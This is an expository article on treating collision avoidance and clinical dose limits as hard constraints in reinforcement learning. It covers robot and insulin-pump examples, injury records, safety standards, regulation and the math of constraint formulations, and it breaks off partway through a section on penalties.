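# Collision avoidance and clinical limits as hard constraints in reinforcement learning

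## Reinforcement learning under constraints, with two examples

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that better-scoring actions become more likely. RL became widely known through programs that play Atari games and Go, and it now also trains walking robots and racing drones. Losing a game hurts no one, but a robot that works near people can hit them, and a controller that gives drugs can give too much. Engineers who use RL in robotics or healthcare therefore usually add limits that the controller must stay within while improving its score. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train controllers under such limits.

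Two examples illustrate most of the ideas. One is a robot arm on a workbench that hands parts to a person standing within its reach. The other is an insulin controller for someone with type 1 diabetes, whose body no longer makes enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and the controller sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over the years, while too much can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness the same night.

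### States, actions and rewards

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, in enough detail to predict what each action would lead to. For the arm, that means joint angles and speeds, the part in the gripper, and the position of the person's hands and head. For the insulin controller, the state has to include both the glucose reading and *insulin on board*, which is insulin already given that has not yet finished lowering blood glucose. Two people can both read 120 mg/dL, but if one of them took a large dose half an hour ago, that person's glucose is about to drop. In practice, the sensors show only part of the state. The arm's camera cannot see behind the person, and people don't enter everything they eat into the pump.

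An *action* is whatever the controller can set, such as motor commands for the arm or a dose for the pump. After each action, the controller receives a *reward*, a number the designer chose to express the task, such as one point for each part handed over or one point for each glucose reading inside the target range. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. Training is divided into *episodes*, which are runs with a beginning and an end. An episode could be one handover for the arm, or one day for the insulin controller, which would make 288 dosing decisions at five-minute steps.

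The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so rewards much further off than 1/(1 − γ) steps hardly matter. With γ = 0.99, that horizon is about 100 steps. For the insulin controller, this is more than eight hours, long enough to cover most of the effect of a dose of fast-acting insulin. For an arm that receives a hundred commands a second, it is only one second. A collision two seconds away carries just 13 per cent of its full weight, so a γ that is reasonable for the insulin controller is far too low for the arm.

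### Costs and budgets

If the designer only deducts points for hitting a person, the arm can make up the loss by completing more handovers. Suppose a handover earns 1 point and a collision loses 50. A faster policy that completes 60 more handovers but causes one more collision scores 10 points higher, so training will favour it.

Researchers therefore often keep a second number, the *cost*, separate from the reward. The cost records harm or a breach of a limit at each step. It might be 1 whenever the arm strikes the person and 0 otherwise, or 1 for every glucose reading below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for a low. The standard model built on this idea is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. ("Markov" refers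 to the requirement that the present state is enough to predict what comes next.) In one line, the problem is:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is the expected total reward over an episode, C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the budget the designer sets. Both totals are usually discounted. If a problem involves several kinds of harm, each gets its own cost and budget.

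The word "expected" matters because it means an average over all the episodes the policy might produce. If the insulin controller has a budget of three low readings a day, or fifteen minutes, and there is no discounting, a policy that lets glucose dip for fifteen minutes every afternoon meets the budget. So does a policy that has no low readings for nineteen days and leaves the patient low for five hours on the twentieth, though doctors would not call the two equally safe.

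### What makes a limit hard

Penalties and budgets impose *soft constraints*. A breach loses points or uses up an allowance, and enough reward can justify it. A *hard constraint* may not be traded for reward and is meant to hold at every step. It is a kind of *state-wise constraint*, which applies at each step rather than to a total or average over the episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts the constraints in the literature into seven types. The strictest requires the cost at every step to stay within its threshold with probability 1.

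In their survey, Kushwaha and colleagues list cases where engineers want a limit that holds at every step, such as a cap on a robot's motor torque, a minimum distance between a vehicle and its surroundings, and a maximum dose at each step of a treatment. The reason is clearest for torque, where exceeding the limit once can permanently ruin the hardware. But the term "hard constraint" is not used consistently. The survey also applies it to CMDP budgets, in the sense that no amount of reward justifies exceeding the budget. A policy that satisfies a hard constraint in this sense can still hit someone on a particular run, so readers need to check which meaning is intended when a method is said to satisfy hard constraints.

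Some limits are also much easier to enforce as hard constraints than others. A designer can cap a single insulin dose with one line of code, because the controller sets the dose, but can't cap glucose that way. Glucose also depends on the meal, exercise, and insulin that the pump delivered two hours ago and can't remove. Similarly, software can limit the arm's speed, but a person can still walk into the arm.

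Engineers often add a *safety filter*, or shield, to constrain the outcome as well as the action. This separate component checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to a breach. A filter for the arm might brake when a hand comes too near. A filter in the pump might withhold a dose if the insulin on board is already enough to bring glucose below the threshold. Both filters rely on predictions, and if a prediction is wrong, the limit may still be breached even though the filter works as designed.

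### Operational restrictions in healthcare

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) also pair these domains in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, giving "collision avoidance in robotics" and "operational restrictions in healthcare" as examples of safety constraints.

*Operational restrictions* include more than dose limits. For drugs, they cover how much a controller may give, how fast, and when, for instance a minimum wait between two large doses of insulin. They also include rules that forbid a machine to act until a clinician approves. For machines that touch patients, they limit how hard a surgical instrument may press on tissue and where its tip may move. Most of these restrictions limit what the machine does, and only indirectly what happens to the patient. That is probably part of their appeal, since limits on the machine's actions are the kind a designer can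 enforce.

For healthcare, Ni and Kamgarpour cite a 2021 review of 38 robots by Kyrarini, Lygerakis and colleagues. *A Survey of Robots in Healthcare* illustrates such limits on working machines. Lio, a care robot with a single arm on a wheeled base, has caps on its speed and force, collision detection, and a soft artificial leather covering. Seven institutions in Germany and Switzerland have tried it. Lokomat, a rehabilitation machine, moves a patient's legs on a treadmill along a path set by the physiotherapist, and its motors yield when the patient moves. One project in the review did use RL. It compared five learning algorithms for a robot arm that holds a cup to a person's mouth, with a sensor in the cup to measure force. Most participants were able-bodied, and one had quadriplegia.

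The review deliberately excludes surgical robots, and drug dosing is not its subject. For collision avoidance, Ni and Kamgarpour cite a 2011 study of simulated helicopter control, in which a helicopter "crashed" if it drifted more than 20 metres from its target, or moved or tilted too far outside set bounds. A crash brought a large loss of reward. By the definitions above, that is a soft limit, and it applied only in a simulator. Collisions and clinical harm are real dangers, but the cited works do little to show that the limits should be hard.

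### Training in a simulator, acting in the world

RL training happens in simulators mainly because it needs an enormous amount of trial and error. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time, and that can repeat an experiment exactly. Collecting real data requires physical hardware and someone to supervise it. The other reason is that mistakes in a simulator are harmless, so a simulated arm can hit a simulated head thousands of times as it learns to avoid collisions. Diabetes researchers similarly use the type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, which replaces patients with a mathematical model of how their glucose responds.

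But no simulator behaves exactly like the real system, and the difference is called the *sim-to-real gap*. Aljalbout and colleagues trace it to many small causes. For example, simulated bodies are usually perfectly rigid, and simulated motors respond without the lag of real ones. Two of the causes they list directly affect the arm working beside a person. Simulated humans tend to be simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, whereas real people are often irrational. Simulators also often lack the safety mechanisms of real workplaces, such as virtual walls that a robot may not cross, so the policy first encounters them after it is deployed.

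A trained policy can make the gap worse, because training rewards whatever scores well in the simulator, including behavior that depends on the simulator's errors. An arm might learn a grip that works only because the simulated friction is too high. An insulin policy might learn to dose aggressively because every virtual patient eats on schedule. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such policies can endanger the robot, its surroundings and any human nearby.

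They also define a *performance gap*, the absolute difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality, and aim to minimise it. This measure is incomplete for safety because, if cost is separate from reward, a policy could earn the same reward in both settings but hit people in only one of them.

*Domain randomization* is a common response to the gap. The designer trains the policy across many simulator settings so that it can tolerate real conditions. In each episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities that are not known exactly. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, joint friction and contact forces. For a robot hand, Ni and Kamgarpour describe drawing surface friction or joint damping from a uniform or truncated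 bell-shaped distribution over a bounded interval. For the insulin controller, the designer could vary each virtual patient's insulin sensitivity, the size and timing of meals, and the sensor error. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), the technique entered robotics around 2017, when Sadeghi and Levine applied it to real-world navigation.

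*Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as having the real world fall within the range of environments seen in training. Whether it does depends on how well the designer guessed that range. If a patient is far more sensitive to insulin than any virtual patient, the training gives no particular reason to trust the policy for that patient. Widening the range helps but tends to make the policy overly cautious, since a robot arm trained to cope with very clumsy coworkers will move slowly around everyone. Some methods adjust the range using data from the real system, but collecting that data requires running the system.

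Mathematicians have proved bounds on the gap that remains after randomization. But *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a pole balanced on a cart, notes that, to the research team's knowledge, all such bounds require, at a minimum, a finite set of actions. Motor commands usually vary continuously, and insulin doses can too.

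*Zero-shot transfer* means using the simulator-trained policy on the real system with no further learning. It saves the expense of real-world practice, but the first real handover still involves a real person. *Test-time interaction* is any action the policy takes on the real robot or patient after training in simulation, including actions taken to keep learning. If learning continues, *safe exploration* requires every policy tried along the way, not just the final one, to satisfy the constraint. Ni and Kamgarpour prove such a guarantee for a constraint on expected total cost.

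*Offline RL* learns a policy from recorded data, such as years of pump logs, without using a simulator or interacting with the system. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data produced by one policy, such as doctors' past dosing decisions, to estimate how a different policy would perform. Neither method puts patients at risk while the computation runs. However, if the new policy chooses a dose that nobody in the records gave, the data contain no direct evidence of its effect.

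Two questions remain. Why do engineers and clinicians treat some of these limits as hard, when the standard model of constrained RL works with averages? And how much performance is lost, or harm caused, when a policy moves from the simulator to a real robot or patient?

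## Injury records and the limits that standards set

Most evidence about harm from robots comes from factories. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) confirmed 41 deaths over 26 years by searching the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton" and checking each case by hand. Thirty-four of the deaths involved a robot fixed in one place. In 32 of the 41, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power.

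Maintenance was under way in 24 of the 41 cases. Where the record gives the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. In 1984, for example, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and its arm struck the worker. Another worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted. People who program robots can be hurt in the same way. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes a robot at Tesla's factory in Austin that pinned a software engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. Someone had forgotten to switch off one of the three robots on the line.

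These accidents can happen even when the controller works correctly, because a robot running its normal cycle can kill someone who is standing where the programmer assumed nobody would be. An RL policy could fail in the same way if its training simulations never included a person climbing onto the machine.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. US employers must report any work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in those reports between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers or fracturing the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues recommend collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities. A sensor that can detect only a torso may therefore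 be inadequate for the arm that hands parts to a person.

The largest set of injury claims comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, of which 85 per cent involved at most a week off work. About a fifth were for strains and similar injuries, for instance from lifting parts, rather than collisions. In 202 cases the robot had no power.

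Claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the twenty years, and claims for longer absences fell by 61 per cent. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology may have helped. This is plausible, but they had no count of the robots in use or of the hours people spent near them. Ohio also had far fewer factory jobs in 2020 than in 2001, which would have reduced claims even if robots had become no safer. In Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. We can't use these totals to compare the danger of Korean and American robots without knowing how much people were exposed to them.

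### Humanoids in public

The most recent incidents involve humanoid robots, often at shows with no fence that could stop an arm. On 21 March 2026, a humanoid dancing in China's Shaanxi province swung its arm into a boy's face. According to NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026), the robot was probably a G1, a 35-kilogram model from the Chinese company Unitree, and it continued its programmed routine as handlers pulled it away. Infobae reports that the arm also grazed a second child. At another show in China, a G1 in a clown wig kicked a child in the stomach, but the child was not seriously hurt, according to Știrile ProTV's *VIDEO șocant. Un copil este lovit în burtă de către un robot*.

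In September 2026, a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes that case and another in Saratov, Russia, where a shop's robot began kicking towards a customer who had shoved it. Adevărul points out that the Saratov robot's movements could have come from ordinary programming, contact sensors or a remote operator, although the video went viral as a robot fighting back.

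People share these videos because they are startling, and nobody counts the shows at which nothing happens, so the videos can't be used to estimate an accident rate. They do show that children now stand within reach of machines strong enough to hurt them. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the US company Figure AI, filed a lawsuit on 21 November 2025. He claims that the company dismissed him for warning that its humanoid robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He also says that one of them cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*). Figure AI denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

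Few, if any, of the machines in these records were running an RL policy when they hurt someone. Most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which normally repeat programmed movements. The humanoids may have been running one, since Unitree publishes code for training the G1 with RL, but the news reports don't explain how the controllers in these incidents were trained. The records therefore show what a robot can do to a person, but they can't be used to estimate how often an RL policy would do it.

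### Pumps and insulin systems

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids to a patient at a set rate, have a much longer record of reported harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them from 2005 to 2009, including deaths. Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in those years, and the FDA placed 14 recalls in its most serious class. An adverse event report does not prove that the pump caused the harm, and one event can produce several reports. But the FDA found enough faults in software, screens and keypads, and mechanical parts to start a programme in 2010 to improve pump design.

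Insulin pumps have also been recalled, including pumps that set part of the dose automatically. In 2020, the FDA put a recall of Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series in its most serious class, after more than 26,000 complaints, 2,175 reported injuries and one reported death. A plastic ring that holds the insulin cartridge in place could break, causing the pump to give too much or too little insulin. In 2024, Tandem recalled a phone app for its t:slim X2 pump after 224 reports of injury, because the app crashed repeatedly and drained the pump's battery. Both faults were outside the algorithm that chooses the dose, so even a perfect dosing policy would not have prevented them.

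RL has played almost no part in this record either. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, describe two established ways of choosing the insulin dose. PID control reacts to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Model predictive control forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and picks the dose that should keep it near the target. They describe RL as still experimental, with safety and long-term clinical evidence yet to be established.

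### How close a person may come to a moving arm

The traditional way to protect people from an industrial robot is a fence with a gate that cuts the power. A fence can't work for an arm that hands parts to someone. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, now includes rules for people and robots that share a space, which ISO/TS 15066 set out separately in 2016. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes the revision, which took nearly eight years. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the tool on the end of the arm.

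One method for a shared space is *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors track the distance between the person and the robot, and the robot must slow down or stop before the distance gets too small. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum as:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person could move towards the robot before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor responds. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

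Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the standard assumes when nothing measures it. The arm is moving towards the person at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then stops in 0.3 seconds at constant deceleration. The person can walk for the full 0.4 seconds, which gives 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking, because its average speed during braking is half its starting speed. With 0.20 m for intrusion and sensor error together, the minimum distance is:

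0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

More than half of this distance comes from the person's movement. Doubling the arm's speed with the same brakes would raise the distance to 2.12 m, partly because the person would have longer to walk. Halving the speed would lower it to 0.69 m. Even an arm that barely moves needs 0.36 m, because the person covers 0.16 m during the reaction time and the 0.20 m allowance remains. The arm can't hand someone a part from that far away, so for the handover the designer needs either an arm that has already stopped or a rule that permits contact.

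Under *power and force limiting*, a robot may touch a person, but not too hard. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for different parts of the body, based on tests of when pressure became painful for 100 adult volunteers. If the robot traps a hand or presses steadily on the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. For a brief impact in which the person can move away, the limit is 280 newtons. The specification gives no permitted impact force for the face or skull, so if a robot could hit someone there, its design must prevent the contact rather than just limit the force.

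To convert a force into a speed, the specification treats the body part as a spring. All the energy of the impact compresses the spring, so ½μv² = F²/2k, and the highest permitted speed is:

v = F / √(μk)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H), where m_R and m_H are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the specification's figures give speed limits of about 1.4 m/s for a hit on the hand and 0.6 m/s for a hit on the chest. The chest is softer, but its limit is lower because it has much more mass behind it and can't move out of the way as easily. A sharp edge would require a lower speed because the specification also limits pressure.

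These rules are more detailed than the scoring in most RL examples, where every collision counts as 1. A risk assessment also has to consider how severe a collision would be. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* assigns level 1 to contact that only startles the operator, 4 to cuts and bruises that need treatment, and 5 or 6 to deep cuts or crushing that heals without lasting effects. A policy that minimises the number of collisions might crush one hand to avoid ten light touches that power and force limiting would allow.

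Stopping does not make every robot safe. An arm bolted to the floor can brake and hold its position, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's H2-X fell during a side flip at a demonstration on 22 October 2026, and that part of its leg came off. The designer of such a robot has to specify a safe way of falling as well as a safe distance.

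ISO 10218 also has a narrower scope than its prominence suggests. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025—Robots And Robotic Devices Safety* lists surgical robots, healthcare robots and prosthetics among the exclusions, though the standard's principles can still guide their design. IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotic surgical equipment, and IEC 80601-2-78 covers rehabilitation robots. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots that are not medical devices, such as one that helps a person stand up. ISO 10218 also does not set limits for situations like that of the boy in Shaanxi, because a dance show is not an industrial workplace.

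### Limits a nurse can and cannot override

Hospitals have for years used hard and soft dose limits in programmable infusion pumps, known as smart pumps. The hospital's pharmacists load the pump with a *drug library* that lists the permitted dose range for each drug. If a nurse enters a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump displays a warning, which the nurse can override. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse enters one within it. Suppose a drug has a soft limit of 12 units an hour and a hard limit of 25. If a nurse means to enter 10 but types 100, the pump will not start. A nurse who deliberately enters 15 for an unusual patient can override the warning.

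In constrained RL, the policy determines whether a soft limit is breached, whereas with an infusion pump the nurse decides, and may know things about the patient that are not in the pump or its drug library.

Trbovich, Pinkney and colleagues tested the effect of the two limits in *The Impact of Traditional and Smart Pump Infusion Technology on Nurse Medication Administration Performance in a Simulated Inpatient Unit* (2010). They gave 24 nurses infusion tasks containing planted errors. When the wrong dose was beyond a hard limit, 75 per cent of the nurses corrected it with a smart pump, compared with 38 per cent with a traditional pump that had no library. When the wrong dose was beyond only a soft limit, the type of pump made no significant difference. The experiment was small and involved no real patients, but it suggests that a warning people can dismiss may protect little better than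 no warning.

On real wards, nurses can often avoid both limits by running the pump without its library. *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients* (Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues, 2005) compared periods with the pumps' warnings on and off among heart surgery patients, and found no significant reduction in serious medication errors with the warnings on. Nurses bypassed the library about a quarter of the time, which Rothschild and colleagues thought partly explained the result. Pumps and libraries have improved since 2005, but the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices still set hospitals a target, in its 2020 guidelines, of using the library for at least 95 per cent of infusions.

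Automated insulin systems also limit the doses they deliver. The original version of Tandem's Control-IQ may give an automatic correction if it predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL in half an hour, but only 60 per cent of the calculated dose, up to 6 units, and at most once an hour. Even a capped dose can be dangerous. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, 6 units lower it by 240, so the person's safety still depends on the controller calculating the dose correctly.

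### Rules for machines that set their own doses

IEC 60601-1-10 is the standard for medical devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as automated insulin systems. It calls these devices *physiologic closed-loop controllers*. The manufacturer must examine how the controller responds to disturbances, and must limit its output, such as the insulin dose, where an unlimited output would create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer must also consider the *fallback mode*, which is what the device does when it can no longer control safely. If the glucose sensor falls off, an insulin pump might return to the basal rate, the steady background dose that the patient's doctor has programmed.

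The FDA's 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, calls for similar evidence. It recommends that manufacturers analyse hazards such as wrong sensor readings and users who stop paying attention. It also discusses testing with computer models of patients, provided the manufacturer can show that the model is credible for the purpose. In RL, the simulator used to test a policy may have the same errors as the one used to train it, so an insulin policy could pass thousands of virtual trials because of errors that also helped it in training.

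The FDA also has binding rules for insulin dosing software. When it authorised Control-IQ in 2019, it created a device class called the *interoperable automated glycemic controller*, which covers dosing software that can work with compatible pumps and sensors from different companies. A manufacturer must provide clinical data, test whether people can use the system correctly, secure the communication between the parts and keep a log of important events. The rules don't prescribe an algorithm, so an RL policy could in principle qualify, but good performance in a simulator would not replace data from patients.

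A policy that keeps learning after sale may come to differ from the version the regulator reviewed. The FDA addresses this with a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes the planned changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits occasional updates that engineers test before release. Such a plan would be much harder to write for an insulin policy that adjusts itself to each patient every night, because the tests would also have to be automatic and reliable.

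The European Union addresses learning machines more directly in its Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. An example would be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the robot when they approach. An independent body has to assess these components before sale, so the manufacturer can't certify them alone. The same applies to machines with such a system built in.

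The regulation's rules for control systems are close to a hard constraint in law. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, however much autonomy it has. The manufacturer must also make it possible to correct the machine at any time and to record data about its safety-related decisions. A robot arm could satisfy the first rule with a fixed workspace boundary while RL improved its movements inside it. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that learned in a simulator but no longer changes. A narrow reading would exempt most zero-shot policies, although the sim-to-real gap affects them just as much.

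The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but they will apply later than planned. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Machinery Regulation's rules on learning could therefore apply to some robots more than a year before any of the AI Act's high-risk duties do.

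### The case for hard limits

One reason to prefer hard limits is that they are much easier to verify than a budget for rare harm. An inspector can test a force limit by driving the robot's arm into a gauge, and a separation distance by measuring the robot's reaction time and stopping distance. But if a manufacturer claims that its policy injures someone less than once in a million hours, supporting that claim with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million hours of testing, even if no injury occurs. A thousand robots running day and night would need four months, and the test would have to start again if further training changed the policy substantially.

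The limit can also be enforced separately from the learned controller. If a separate circuit stops the arm when a person comes within 1.09 m, the inspector doesn't need to understand the neural network that moves the arm. Engineers can retrain the network to work faster without changing the circuit, provided that the arm's speed, load and braking stay within the values they used to calculate the distance. The safety filters that theorists analyse are attractive in practice for the same reasons.

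Independent safety checks are reliable only under certain conditions, though. In the insulin system, the check on the dose may use the same glucose sensor as the policy, so a false high reading can cause errors in both. In the workplace, the separation distance is too short if the tool is heavier than expected and the arm takes longer to stop. Safety circuits can also fail. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required them to have dangerous failures less than once in a million hours on average. A thousand robots running continuously accumulate a million hours in about six weeks. In engineering practice, then, a "hard" limit is one with a very low failure rate, which is weaker than the mathematical ideal of a limit that holds with probability 1.

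The most obvious drawback is that the separation formula makes a robot slow down for a person who might rush towards it, even though nearly everyone who walks past will keep their distance. A factory may respond by buying a fence or by leaving the job to a person. Leaving it to a person isn't necessarily safer. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* reports on research into US workplaces from 2005 to 2011, where an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. A strict limit that keeps a robot out of a dangerous job may prevent fewer injuries than workers continue to suffer doing that job themselves.

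That result predates most use of robots alongside people without fences, so it is weak evidence against limits on contact. It better supports measuring distance and speed accurately. A sensor that shows the person is standing still, or an arm that brakes faster, can reduce the required distance without allowing more harm. RL could also help by finding movements that do the same work while staying further from the person.

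Hard limits also block justified exceptions. A cancer patient who has taken opioids for months may need a dose that would stop another patient's breathing. If the hard limit is too low, the nurse has to find a way around it during an emergency, and running the pump outside the drug library removes every other limit as well. A hospital can reduce this problem by setting the hard limit above any dose a patient could plausibly need, with a soft limit below it. It can also add a palliative care entry with higher limits to the library. But the hospital has to predict which exceptions will arise, and a hard limit that accommodates every patient will allow overdoses for most of them.

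Workarounds affect machines as much as pumps. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises a US case from February 2019. An employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck the employee, who went to hospital with ruptured intestines. An interlock normally prevents a machine from running while its door is open, so it offers no protection once the door has closed with someone inside.

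A supporter of hard limits can reply that the limit failed there because the designer measured whether the door was closed, when what mattered was whether anyone was inside. People also need a legitimate way to do their work. ISO 10218 includes a manual mode at reduced speed, so a technician who needs to watch the arm move up close doesn't have to defeat the interlock. Hospitals can review their pump override logs and correct limits that nurses dismiss every day. If nurses have good reason to override 95 warnings in 100, they are likely to dismiss the other five as well.

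These replies work best for quantities that a sensor can measure reliably and a machine can control quickly. Force, distance and insulin dose often qualify. Blood glucose does not, because fast-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak, as Al-Dhaleai and colleagues note. A robot arm that gets too close can brake within a third of a second, but a patient who has received too much insulin has to eat to bring their glucose back up.

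## Theory of hard limits, average limits and penalties

To train an arm that doesn't hit people, a designer has to express "do not collide" as a formula. The table gives the four formulas researchers use most. The cost c_t is 1 if the arm hits someone at step t and 0 if it doesn't. J(π) is again the policy's expected total reward, and C(π) is its expected total cost.

| Kind of limit | Formula |
|---|---|
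| Penalty in the reward | maximise J(π) − λ·C(π) |
| Budget on expected total cost | maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d |
| Bound on the probability of any breach | maximise J(π) subject to P(c_t > 0 at any step) ≤ δ |
| State-wise limit | maximise J(π) subject to c_t ≤ w at every step, with probability 1 |

In the first formula, λ is the number of points deducted for each collision. In the last formula, w is the highest cost the designer accepts at any step, and it is 0 for collisions.

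A policy that collides once in 5 per cent of episodes exactly meets a budget of 0.05 expected undiscounted collisions per episode. If the arm runs 200 episodes a day, that policy hits someone ten times a day on average.

The same policy also meets a 5 per cent bound on the probability of any breach. But this bound doesn't limit the number of collisions within an episode, so a policy could hit the person ten times in 5 per cent of episodes and still meet it. Its expected number of collisions would be 0.5, ten times the budget of 0.05. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of any breach is never higher than the expected number of breaches, so any policy that meets the budget also meets the bound. A designer who wants to keep collisions to at most 5 per cent of episodes can therefore set a budget of 0.05 and use budget methods, which are simpler.

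Discounting breaks this guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A robot arm that receives a hundred commands a second could hit someone three seconds into every episode and still stay within a discounted budget of 0.05.

Some methods bound the probability of a breach at each step instead of over the whole episode. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) notes that such a bound does not guarantee safety over the whole operation. If the risks were independent, an insulin controller that is safe with 99.9 per cent probability at each of its 288 daily decisions would breach the limit on about one day in four.

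Only the state-wise limit excludes all these policies, but the term "state-wise" has two meanings. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step of every run. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same term for a problem that limits only the expected cost at each step.

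The SCPO algorithm limits the highest cost in an episode, because a separate constraint for each step takes too much computation when episodes are long. It keeps a running maximum and adds up the increases. If the costs are 2, 5, 3 and 7, the increases are 2, 3, 0 and 2, and their sum is the maximum, 7. This turns the maximum into a total, which standard RL methods can handle. However, SCPO limits only the average of that maximum over many episodes. Suppose a robot arm's peak contact force is 90 newtons in 95 per cent of episodes and 290 newtons in the rest. The average peak is 100 newtons, which is below the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand, but one episode in twenty exceeds even the 280-newton limit for a brief impact.

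*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by limiting the average peak plus a multiple of the peak's variance. A policy with rare but severe peaks has a high variance, so it breaks this limit unless the multiple is very small. The resulting limit holds with high probability, which is stronger than a limit on the average but weaker than the state-wise limit in the table.

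A designer can also convert an allowance for a whole episode into a state-wise limit by adding the unused part to the state. Wachi and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if every run must stay within the allowance. Suppose a patient may receive at most 40 units of insulin a day and has already had 38. The limit on the next dose is then 2 units, and a program can check the dose against it before the pump delivers any insulin.

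### The case for putting a price on harm

Suppose a robot arm can take a shortcut that earns 10 points or a safe path that earns 8. The shortcut causes a collision 1 per cent of the time. With a penalty of λ per collision, the shortcut scores 10 − 0.01λ on average, so the optimal policy takes the safe path only if λ is above 200. If the shortcut causes a collision 0.1 per cent of the time, λ has to be above 2,000.

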